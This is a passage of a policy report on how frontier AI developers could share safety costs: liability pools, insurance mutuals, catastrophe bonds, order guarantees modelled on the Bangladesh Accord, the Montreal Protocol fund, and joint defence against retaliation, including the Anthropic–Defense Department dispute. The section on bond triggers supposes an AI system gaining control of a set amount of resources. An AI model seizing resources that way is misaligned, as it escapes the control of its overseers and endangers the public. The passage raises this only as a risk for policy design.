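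Shipowners have a similar arrangement in their mutual clubs, which insure them against claims for injured crew, damaged cargo and oil spills. A club can ask its members for more money after a bad year, and the largest clubs share their biggest claims with one another. Because clubs cover many ships and small claims are frequent, they can base an owner's premium on the owner's record. A nuclear insurer has few serious accidents to learn from and has to rely more on inspections. An insurer for AI catastrophes would also have few accidents to learn from, and its inspectors would lack the decades of engineering standards that nuclear inspectors can use.

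### Three proposals for AI developers

The proposal closest to Price-Anderson is Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). Under it, if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which surviving insurers help pay the claims of a failed competitor's customers.

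Each developer's share would depend on its level of risk. Friedman expects the shared exposure to make developers monitor each other and perhaps agree on safety practices and outside audits. They would also have a reason to give away tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models. Such tools earn little because rivals can copy them, but under this plan, making a rival safer would reduce everyone's potential bill.

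The plan works only if courts hold the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges. American law on this is unsettled. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report risks but does not focus on making them liable for harm, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Price-Anderson avoided much of this difficulty by making reactor owners accept liability in advance.

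Friedman also suggests that developers could insure their new obligations through a mutual. Many of the largest American law firms insure themselves this way, although they compete for clients and could buy commercial insurance. The mutual could offer basic cover to any developer that met minimum safety standards, and more to those that took further precautions. A developer that stayed out would still owe its share after a catastrophe, but it would have to find the money itself.

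Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) goes further and recommends that the law require insurance. Its ideal insurer is a specialised monopoly, preferably a mutual, that would cover a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A developer could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the company would then be checking itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

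Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, would bring in money from outside the industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that each developer set up a separate legal entity to hold investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly fee. If a defined catastrophe happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damage.

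The fee would rise or fall with an independent score of the developer's safety practices. Under the proposal, the fee would be 10% to 14% of the cover each year, assuming an average annual loss of 2% and a generous reward for bearing uncertainty. Five developers that each paid $10 million a year could buy a total of roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover.

| Proposal | Who pays | When | How much | If a developer stays out |
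|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | The other frontier developers | After a catastrophe that the responsible developer cannot pay for | The unpaid damage, divided by riskiness | It cannot, unless it is beyond the law's reach |
| Compulsory mutual | Its members | In regular premiums, and after a loss if the rules allow it | Amounts set by the insurer | It breaks the law |
| Catastrophe bonds | Developers pay the fee; investors pay for the damage | Fees yearly; damage after a defined trigger | About $10 million a year per developer | It has no cover, and may lose its licence if regulators require bonds |

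A foreign developer with no American assets could probably ignore a residual liability law. It would still benefit if the other developers became safer, and it would not have to pay for their accidents.

### One accident and five developers

Suppose developers A, B, C, D and E belong to a residual liability pool, and E causes an accident that does $20 billion of damage. E can pay $8 billion before it goes bankrupt, so the other four must pay the remaining $12 billion. The table shows three ways to divide it, using invented figures in billions of dollars. The risk grade is 0.5 for the most careful company and 2 for the least careful.

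| | Annual revenue | Risk grade | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Shares by revenue × risk grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| B | 30 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| C | 20 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| D | 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Equal shares, as in Price-Anderson, would cost D 30% of a year's revenue. Shares based on revenue would be easier for D to afford, but A would pay the most despite being the most careful. Adjusting for risk would halve A's bill and double D's. If A could prove that it deserved its grade, its caution would save it $2.4 billion after this accident.

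With an annual limit of 5% of revenue, the four could pay at most $5 billion in the first year, and D would not finish paying until the fifth year. If D went bankrupt before paying anything, the others would have to divide its $2.4 billion bill. At the same risk-adjusted rates, this would add $0.6 billion to A's bill and $0.9 billion each to B's and C's.

Even with the best formula, A pays $2.4 billion for an accident it did not cause. The pool benefits A only if it prevents enough accidents, or slows careless rivals enough, to be worth that risk.

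Suppose that, before the accident, E has a 1% chance of causing it in any year, and that inspections costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. They would save the other four an average of $60 million a year, three times their cost. But B and C would each save only $18 million, and A and D only $12 million, so none of them would pay for the inspections alone. The four therefore need a joint inspectorate and a way to make everyone contribute. E would save another $40 million, but it might lose more than that if inspections delayed its models.

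When the others start to pay also affects how careful E will be. If they pay only after E has run out of money, E loses $8 billion in this accident with or without the pool, so the pool does not add to moral hazard. If they start to pay once the damage reaches $3 billion, E loses only $3 billion and the others owe $17 billion.

Friedman nevertheless doubts that bankruptcy is always the right trigger. E might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous company might buy its technology and hire its staff. He suggests that the others could lend the money, or that a developer needing their help could lose access to government grants. A loan would keep E in business and still leave it with most of the cost, provided it survived long enough to repay.

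### Premiums that ignore safety

Insurance against hacking is a discouraging precedent. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand this market, hoping insurers would reward good security with lower premiums. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff explain in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that most insurers came to base prices on a client's revenue and industry. A company that improved its security therefore usually paid the same premium as before.

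Insurers had good reasons for this. As Thomas noted, the data were proprietary and soon out of date. Properly inspecting a large company's network was expensive, so insurers mostly sent questionnaires. A client could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, and still have forgotten to enable it on old accounts. Some insurers also avoided collecting details of an attack because people suing the client might obtain them.

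Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same to happen with AI, where data are even scarcer and the systems harder to assess. They want regulators to require testing and incident reports instead of waiting for insurers to do it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more hopeful and credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can insist on a simple precaution more easily than it can judge how well a complicated system works.

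Trout argues that the effect of insurance depends on the kind of insurer. Insurance can reduce harm if the insurer's monitoring and pricing do more good than the moral hazard does damage, and he thinks this is most likely for catastrophes, where ordinary market pressure is weak. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how insurers competing for a growing market skip expensive inspections. A monopoly mutual would not face that pressure and could insist on inspections, as NEIL already does.

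This seems the best answer to the cyber comparison, but it leaves open what to inspect. The score that would set the price of AI catastrophe bonds does not exist yet. AI Frontiers suggests building it from the work of METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI safety institute, which all test models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could check what outside tests miss, such as whether staff follow the company's safety rules.

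Friedman's formula has the same weakness as cyber premiums. He suggests estimating riskiness from a developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue, all of which measure size. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe as much as before, and a small careless one would owe less than a large careful one, as D does when the five developers divide the bill by revenue. Careful members would then subsidise careless ones, and in a voluntary pool the careful members would be the first to leave. The formula would need to include some measure of care, even a rough one such as whether the developer had passed an independent audit.

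### Losses larger than the pool

An AI catastrophe could also cost more than any of these pools could pay. Friedman cites cost estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic in the United States. The proposed catastrophe bonds would cover less than half a percent of the damage from a disaster the size of Katrina.

Nuclear insurance has the same limit. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Price-Anderson Act would cap liability for a similar accident in the United States at $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the law guarantees victims a source of money, and that they probably get it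 faster than through an ordinary lawsuit.

A pool can still influence behaviour without covering all the damage. If E in the example could do $100 billion of damage, it would risk only its own $8 billion, but the other four would have far more at stake and good reason to watch it. However, if the law capped the pool's payments at $12 billion, members would have no more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $20 billion one. A cap would make the pool easier for developers to accept, but it would leave the largest risks with the public.

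A pool with few members is less able to absorb losses. Insurers normally count on most clients being unaffected when one has an accident, but frontier developers use similar methods, so the same flaw or attack could affect several of them. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the developers' customers are also exposed together, because a large share of businesses rely on a few models. AI Frontiers predicts that a serious AI accident would make AI companies' shares fall sharply. Pool members might therefore have to raise billions just when investors wanted to sell.

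But a small pool should be better at policing its members. Each of the four surviving developers in the example pays between a fifth and a third of the unpaid damage under the risk-adjusted formula, compared with about 1% for a reactor under Price-Anderson. Four companies can also watch a fifth far more closely than the owners of 94 reactors can watch one. A pool of frontier developers would probably have to accept that it spreads losses badly, and use bonds or a public guarantee to bring in outside money for the largest losses.

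### What insurers offer in 2026

Developers and their customers can already insure some ordinary AI risks. A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI, and start-ups such as AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch are competing to help them price it, according to an AIUC employee writing for the Institute for Law & AI. Many older policies also cover harm from AI without mentioning AI, although some insurers have begun to exclude such harm.

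In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They expect the market to grow as the market for insurance against hacking did, which they value at $16.5 billion in the United States. The growth of hacking insurance is a good reason to expect that companies will be able to buy AI cover, but not that the cover will make AI safer.

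Insurers' main difficulty is still that they can't see what they are insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, in which generative AI failed three of the nine tests that insurers use to judge whether they can cover a new risk and came under strain on five more. Insurers often don't know which models a client uses or whether its claimed safeguards exist. A mutual of frontier developers would start with an advantage because its members build the models and understand each other's work better than an ordinary insurer could.

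Catastrophes remain largely uninsured. In January 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the market could not provide liability cover for extreme AI accidents, because insurers had no history of losses to set prices from and a single accident could exceed any one insurer's capital. It argues that even a failed bond sale would be useful, since investors' refusal of a plausible price might mean the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they could not tell what would trigger a loss. A court ruling on damages would be an accurate trigger but could take years. An automatic trigger, such as an AI system gaining control of a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment but might require it when nobody had been harmed.

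## Guaranteed orders and funds that pay the cost of safety

A liability pool pays only after an accident. A company that stops work to prevent one can get help from customers who promise to keep buying, or from an outside fund that pays the extra cost of working safely. Neither depends on windfall payments from rivals. Clothing brands made the best-documented promise of this kind to factories in Bangladesh, after the worst accident in the industry's history.

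### The Rana Plaza collapse

On 23 April 2013, workers at Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, noticed deep cracks in its walls and pillars. A local engineer declared it unsafe and the police ordered everyone out. *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, New York University, 2018) recounts that the owner insisted all was well, and the managers of the five clothing factories inside told their employees to return on 24 April or risk losing their jobs. The building collapsed that morning and killed 1,134 people.

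Any factory that closed for repairs was at a disadvantage to its competitors, because Western brands changed their orders often, set tight deadlines and could buy from thousands of other factories. Most factories earned profit margins in the low single digits, so they had little money for repairs and could hardly afford to lose a customer.

### What the brands promised

Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the five-year *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history by the body that now runs the programme, 40 brands signed at first and 220 had joined by July 2015. Each brand accepted four main duties:

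- For at least the first two years, it would order as much from its main factories as it had in the year before the agreement, or more. These factories had to account for about 65% of its production in Bangladesh.
- It would negotiate terms that made it "financially feasible" for those factories to carry out the required repairs. It could also lend them money, invest jointly with them or pay for the work directly.
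- It would warn any factory that refused to take part, and stop buying from it if the warnings failed.
- It would help pay for the inspections in proportion to its production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

Factories that closed for repairs had to keep paying their workers for up to six months. A closure therefore cost a factory wages as well as sales, which made the promise of future orders more valuable.

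A chief inspector, independent of the brands, unions and factories, ran the inspections. He had to finish each report within two weeks and publish it within six weeks. Disputes went to a committee of three company and three union representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO). Either side could appeal the committee's decision to binding arbitration, and national courts could enforce the result.

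The order guarantee applied only if the orders were "commercially viable for each company", a phrase the agreement did not define. It covered the volume of orders but not their price, so a brand could keep its promise by buying the same number of shirts for less money. Outsiders could not check the volumes, because the public list of factories did not show which brand bought from which factory or how much.

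Most American brands stayed out because they feared open-ended liability. Walmart, Gap and others formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 29 member companies and no union representatives on its board. It also inspected factories and dropped those that refused to make repairs.

### Who paid for the repairs

*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that by March 2018 the Accord's inspectors had found 131,953 hazards in 1,621 factories and confirmed the repair of 97,235. The programme cost about $11 million a year. Its members had stopped doing business with 96 factories, and its inspectors had found 50 buildings so weak that they had to be temporarily evacuated.

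Barrett and colleagues counted 17 accidents that killed at least five people or injured at least ten in 2013, and between two and five a year from 2014 to 2017. The count includes factories outside both programmes, so the Accord may not have caused the whole decline. Much of the expensive work was unfinished. Only 127 of the Accord's active factories, or 8%, had completed every repair identified in their first inspection, and 823 still lacked adequate fire alarms.

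The repairs cost about $250,000 per factory on average, and the factories paid for most of them. The Accord had arranged financial help from brands at only about 100 factories, partly because many owners preferred to borrow locally or use their own cash. Walmart offered $50 million in loan guarantees, but its suppliers mostly found other finance. C&A, a European retailer, did more than most, paying for repairs at two long-standing suppliers and giving others better terms, such as larger orders. Its suppliers had completed 92% of their repairs, compared with 85% across the Accord.

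Meanwhile, brands were paying less for the clothes. Anner surveyed 223 factories and found that the average price of a garment fell from $5.03 in 2011 to $4.64 in 2016. Rubana Huq, who ran one of the country's largest manufacturers, asked brands for another 15 to 20 cents a garment, about half the drop. At an extra 15 cents, a factory would have had to sell about 1.7 million garments to recover $250,000.

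An LSE blog quotes a manager who complained that buyers would not lend him money or "even commit to giving us guaranteed orders", even though brands had already promised in writing to maintain their orders. A five-year research project, summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, also found that factories had to pay for safety without raising their prices.

Some factories had no way to pay for repairs. In 2016, the ILO and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private investment arm, estimated that the industry still needed $635 million of repairs. About $187 million in credit was available, leaving a gap of $448 million, as RMG Bangladesh reported. *Determining the True Cost of Remediating Bangladesh’s RMG Sector*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the $635 million estimate far too low, partly because it included too few factories.

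The same centre's *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017) argues that neither programme firmly obliged brands to pay for repairs. Anner reads the Accord differently and attributes much of its success to brands' binding duty to make repairs affordable. The Accord's text supports a middle position, because a brand had to ensure that its suppliers could afford the work but could choose how, and nobody had set an amount.

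### Two claims against brands

The unions tested that duty in 2016, when they brought claims against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused the brands of failing to make factories meet repair deadlines and of failing to negotiate terms that would let the factories afford the work, according to *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* by IndustriALL, one of the two unions.

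In September 2017, the arbitrators agreed to hear both cases but kept the brands' names secret. The first brand settled in December and the second in January 2018, two months before the planned hearing. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) records that both brands had fulfilled their settlements by June.

IndustriALL reported that the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. The repair money comes to at most about $13,300 per factory, or roughly 5% of the average cost of repairs. This doesn't show that the brand paid too little, because the factories may already have done much of the work and other brands bought from some of them too.

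The settlements showed that unions could make a brand pay, but because the cases settled, the arbitrators never ruled on what "financially feasible" required. The two-year order guarantee remained untested because the unions' claims were about repairs and their financing.

### The agreement since 2018

More than 190 brands signed a second agreement in 2018. A Bangladeshi body representing brands, factories and unions took over the inspections in 2020. The current Bangladesh Safety Agreement dates from 2023. In September 2026, the International Accord announced that 300 brands had signed its wider agreement, which also covers Pakistan. These brands buy about $26 billion of goods a year from the two countries.

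The Bangladesh programme covered 1,759 factories and 246 brands at the end of August 2026, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*. Factories had completed an average of 81% of their repairs, but hundreds still had outstanding hazards. The Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026. Brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal in April, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*.

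During Bangladesh's political upheaval in August 2024, the International Accord urged brands to honour their commitment to long-term sourcing from the country. A brand can keep buying from a country while dropping any one factory there, so this kind of commitment protects an individual factory much less than a guaranteed order does.

Some brands also stay out of safety agreements. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* lists Hugo Boss and LPP among four that did not intend to sign the renewed agreement in Pakistan. A brand that does not sign can still buy from a factory that other brands helped to make safe.

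### Paying the extra cost from a common fund

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, handles the cost more precisely. Developing countries were reluctant to give up cheap coolants and other ozone-depleting chemicals if their industries had to pay for the change. So in 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. An executive committee with equal numbers of developed and developing countries approves the spending.

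The incremental cost is the difference between what a factory spends to comply and what it would have spent anyway. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to replace its coolant and the gas in its insulating foam. With invented figures, the calculation might be:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $900,000 |
| Part of the equipment that only adds capacity | −$150,000 |
| Dearer materials for one year, at $3 for each of 100,000 refrigerators | +$300,000 |
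| Savings on energy and maintenance | −$50,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,000,000 |

If a company from a developed country owns 30% of the factory, the Fund deducts that share and pays $700,000. It also does not pay to convert production lines installed after July 1995. The cut-off date limits moral hazard, because without it a company could build a polluting factory and then collect money to clean it up.

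Donor countries have pledged more than $5 billion since 1991, including a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Developing countries had almost entirely stopped making and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by 2010. The treaty also banned these chemicals on a fixed schedule and restricted trade with countries that had not joined, so the money was only part of the reason.

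The Fund has even paid companies to stop producing. In 1999, it approved $150 million to help China end its CFC production over about ten years. This is closer to a safety halt than a grant for new equipment is, but it was an easier case because the closures were permanent and inspectors could count the tonnes that a plant no longer made. A frontier developer that halts a model expects to return to the same market, and it would be asking for compensation for sales it had not yet made.

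### Paying the difference between two prices

A carbon contract for difference protects a producer whose cleaner method costs more than its competitors' methods. The producer and a government agree on a price for each tonne of carbon dioxide that the cleaner method avoids. The government then pays:

payment per tonne = agreed price − market price of carbon

Suppose a steelmaker needs €120 per tonne of CO2 avoided to cover the extra cost of cleaner steel, and the market price of an emission permit is €70. The government pays the remaining €50. If the steelmaker avoids a million tonnes of CO2 in a year, it receives €50 million. If the permit price later rises to €140, the steelmaker pays back €20 per tonne under a two-way contract, because rivals using the old method now bear a higher cost than it does.

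Germany awarded its first 15 contracts of this kind in 2024, which run for 15 years and could cost the government up to €2.8 billion. Companies bid for them, and asking for less support per tonne improves their chance of winning. This discourages them from exaggerating their costs, which would be just as useful in a fund for AI safety.

A similar contract could cover some of a developer's continuing costs, such as stronger security or monitoring for dangerous uses. But no market price exists for the safety of an AI model. A rival might charge less because it skipped those safeguards, or because it found a cheaper way to run the model. The contract also pays only for what a producer makes by the cleaner method, so a steelmaker that shuts its plant collects nothing. A developer that holds back a model would also collect nothing.

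### What the AI Safety Fund pays for

The closest thing to a common fund among frontier developers is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The companies and several philanthropists started the fund that October with more than $10 million. It gives grants to independent researchers, mainly to develop ways to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and to study how to reduce the risks.

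This research can lower the direct cost of safety for every developer, since all of them can use a better test. But the fund doesn't pay a developer that fails the test. In the earlier example of a 60-day halt, developer A lost $180 million in profit, or $3 million a day. Even if the fund's rules had allowed it to pay A, its initial $10 million would have covered only a little over three days of that loss.

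A much larger research fund would still leave the main problem unsolved. A grant covers spending that a researcher can budget for in advance, such as salaries and computing time, but a developer's lost sales depend on how long the halt lasts and what its rivals release in the meantime. Better tests might even make halts more frequent by finding dangers that developers would otherwise miss.

### An order guarantee for a halted developer

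Customers could protect a developer more directly by promising not to leave during a halt. Such a guarantee could use much of the Accord's structure while closing some of its gaps.

| Term | In the Accord | For a developer under a safety halt |
|---|---|---|
| Start | When the agreement began | When an independent evaluator confirms the danger |
| Size of orders | At least the previous year's volume | At least the customer's average monthly spending before the halt, at agreed prices |
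| Duration | At least two years | Until the evaluator clears the model, up to a fixed limit |
| Supplier's duty | To accept inspections and make repairs | To do the agreed safety work and keep its older models running |
| Customer's way out | Orders are no longer commercially viable | The older models fall below an agreed level of service |
| Checking | Inspection reports are public, order volumes are not | An auditor sees both the safety work and the orders |

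Suppose customers responsible for $200 million of A's $300 million in lost sales had signed such a guarantee. A would have kept those sales and, at its 60% margin, $120 million in profit, reducing its lost profit from $180 million to $60 million. If those customers had demanded a 10% discount for using an older model, A would have lost another $20 million, for a total of $80 million. A would have saved less if customers who would have stayed anyway had also received the discount.

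The guarantee also avoids the hardest calculation in a compensation pool, which is how much B or C gained from A's halt, because the customers keep paying A. But those customers have to do without the newest model for a while, and each would prefer that others did so instead. Large customers, including governments, would probably have to sign together, as the clothing brands did.

A halt in training needs a longer guarantee, because most of the loss comes after training resumes. To cover that loss, the guarantee could, for example, continue after the halt for as long as the halt lasted.

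No frontier developer appears to have announced an order guarantee triggered by a safety halt, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned one when it slowed down in 2026. Ordinary contracts offer some of the same protection, since a customer that has committed to a year's spending can't easily take the money elsewhere during a pause. But the customer can still leave when the contract ends, and it hasn't promised to accept a delay for safety.

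## Joint defence against retaliation

A joint defence tries to deter retaliation by ensuring in advance that whoever punishes a company would face consequences. Retaliation is deliberate, so the punisher might choose otherwise if those consequences were serious enough. If the defence works, there is no loss for a compensation pool to repay. Companies cannot easily dissuade a customer from leaving a halted developer for a rival's newer model, because the customer is pursuing its own interests.

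Retaliation is most dangerous when it comes from a government, which can stop buying from a company and also forbid others to deal with it. Medieval merchants had a similar problem with the rulers of the cities where they traded.

### Why a ruler could cheat one merchant

A ruler who wanted foreign trade would promise to protect visiting merchants in return for a tax. Once they arrived with their goods, he could rob them, or save money by letting others rob them. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue that merchant guilds made such promises believable. Greif presents the full model in a later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

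Suppose 1,000 merchants each bring goods worth 100 to a city every year. The city takes 10% of the goods' value in tax and spends 6% on protection, which leaves it 4%, or 4,000 a year. Money due next year is worth 90% as much as money today, so an income that starts next year and never ends is worth nine times its annual amount.

Trade has grown until one more merchant would add almost nothing to the total, because the others could make nearly all the sales he would. If n merchants stay away, the city's trade falls by only 0.1 × n². The city then cheats one merchant and saves the 6 it would have spent protecting him.

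| Who stays away afterwards | Trade lost each year | Value today of the city's lost income |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| The victim and nine friends | 10 | 3.6 |
| All 1,000 merchants | 100,000 | 36,000 |

If the city cheats one merchant, his boycott alone costs it almost nothing. Word of mouth doesn't help much, since the city still comes out ahead if nine friends join him. The merchants need an organisation that can find out about the abuse, decide whether it broke the agreement and announce an embargo to everyone. If all 1,000 merchants are ready to leave, the city has no reason to cheat, because even cheating all of them at once would save it 6,000 and cost it 36,000.

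In general, write τ for the tax rate, c for the cost of protection as a share of trade, and δ for the value today of one unit of money due next year. A complete embargo deters cheating if

c ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (τ − c).

The left side is what the city saves by cheating, and the right side is the future profit it gives up. The condition simplifies to c ≤ δτ, or 6% ≤ 9% in the example. A higher tax makes the ruler more trustworthy, because he has more to lose.

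An embargo also tempts merchants to break it. With most merchants gone, each one who returns is worth a lot to the city, so the city has good reason to treat him well. In the example, the city could credibly promise safety to about 909 embargo-breakers, relying only on each one's threat to leave if cheated. It would keep more than 99% of its trade and lose future income worth about 300. Cheating 60 merchants together would save it 360, so it could profit despite the embargo.

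The guild therefore has to punish members who break the embargo. Many guilds could do this because they controlled trade in their members' home towns, where only members enjoyed certain privileges. A merchant who ignored an embargo could lose his livelihood at home. Under Flemish rules of 1240, any other merchant who traded, lodged or ate with him had to pay a fine.

### How German merchants forced Bruges to keep its word

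Bruges granted German merchants trading privileges in 1252 and then repeatedly violated them. In 1280 the Germans and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg. Two years later Bruges promised better treatment, and the merchants returned. The city kept its word to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans.

The German merchants' office in Bruges had no power over merchants in their home towns, so it could not stop them from trading during an embargo. The towns began to enforce embargoes in 1284, when they embargoed Norway for plundering a German ship. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every German trading office abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans embargoed Bruges by themselves, and this time Bruges respected the resulting agreement for decades.

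In 1358 the German towns, by now a league called the Hansa, imposed another embargo and threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges tried to buy off Cologne with trading privileges, but Cologne refused. Bruges gave in two years later.

The history fits the model well, though other explanations are possible. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, agree that guilds could support trade, but argue that guilds needed only the ability to restrict their membership, not a way to punish embargo-breakers.

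The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie doubts that guilds were so benign. According to a summary of her work in P2P Foundation's *Merchant Guilds*, guilds obtained monopolies from rulers and enthusiastically enforced them. Greif replies that a pure cartel would have reduced trade, and that powerful rulers would have had little reason to help foreigners form one. Genoa's trade with North Africa had never exceeded 500 lire a year before a security agreement in 1161, after which it more than doubled, even though the agreement cut customs duties only slightly. But a ruler might have tolerated a cartel in return for a share of its profits. Greif also accepts that the Hansa later crushed competing merchants to protect its own position. An organisation that can discipline its members during an embargo can also run a cartel, so developers who formed such an organisation would face the same suspicion.

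### Vaccine makers, universities and law firms

Modern groups have promised to stand together against political pressure, but with much weaker means of enforcement than the Hansa had.

On 8 September 2020, the chief executives of nine companies developing COVID-19 vaccines, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, signed a public pledge. They promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a large final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November, and many people feared that he would press companies or regulators to move too soon.

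The pledge had no funding and named no penalty or inspector. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech still had results from such trials when they applied for US authorisation on 20 November, as did Moderna when it applied ten days later. The pledge may have helped each company resist pressure by showing that its rivals would not apply early either. But in October the US Food and Drug Administration had asked for about two months of safety data after the last dose, which made an application before the election almost impossible, so the companies would probably have waited even without the pledge.

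The universities' plan was more ambitious. In March 2025, the senate of Rutgers University called for a "mutual academic defense compact" among the 18 universities of the Big Ten, an athletic and academic alliance. The Trump administration was then cutting research funding to universities it accused of tolerating antisemitism or breaking other federal rules. Members of the compact would pay into a common fund and provide lawyers, expert witnesses and public support to any university under political attack.

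That would have been a real defence pool, but the senate could only advise the university's leaders. Senates at several other universities passed similar resolutions, which did not commit their administrations to pay anything. The federal government froze about $790 million in research money for Northwestern, a Big Ten member, that April. Northwestern settled on its own in November for $75 million.

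Large law firms had an even clearer chance to act together. In early 2025, Trump issued executive orders against several firms that had employed his opponents or taken cases he disliked. The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings, suspended their lawyers' security clearances and threatened their clients' government contracts. Paul Weiss, one of the targets, made a deal within a week and promised $40 million of free legal work for causes it shared with the administration. Eight more firms made deals to avoid similar treatment, bringing the total to $940 million.

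Paul Weiss's chairman, Brad Karp, told his staff that he had hoped other firms would come to the firm's defence, but that some had instead tried to recruit its lawyers and take its clients. The government's attack on one firm gave the others a chance to win business, the same temptation that embargo-breakers face.

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued. Each won in a federal district court, and the government appealed. More than 500 firms signed a brief in support of Perkins Coie, but most of the largest did not. The signatories spent little and did not agree to turn away Perkins Coie's clients. The four victories show that a target can sometimes defend itself without a pact if it has the money and the nerve to go to court.

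### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's models with few complaints since 2024. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department's work prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, bases its account of the dispute mostly on undisputed facts.

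In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous attacks and surveillance. It argued that its models could not yet carry out such attacks reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so other developers faced the same demand.

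Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a "supply chain risk" and cutting it off from the Department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply its models without the restrictions.

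Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. This went far beyond refusing to buy from the company, because it threatened Anthropic's sales to contractors for non-military work.

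More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

### What rivals and their employees did

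OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department within hours of Hegseth's statement. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said much of what OpenAI and the Department had told people about them was lies. Whether or not the safeguards were sound, the deal gave the government a replacement for Anthropic when Anthropic most needed it not to have one.

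Employees were more willing to help. Hundreds of workers at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to hold to the same two limits. After Anthropic sued, 38 employees of major AI companies supported it in the California court, arguing that the punishment would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists a brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in Washington in their personal capacities. Four technology trade associations filed another.

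All this helped put the case before the judges, but it did not require any company to turn down work. A conditional commitment among the developers would have needed their executives' signatures.

### Two courts and two answers

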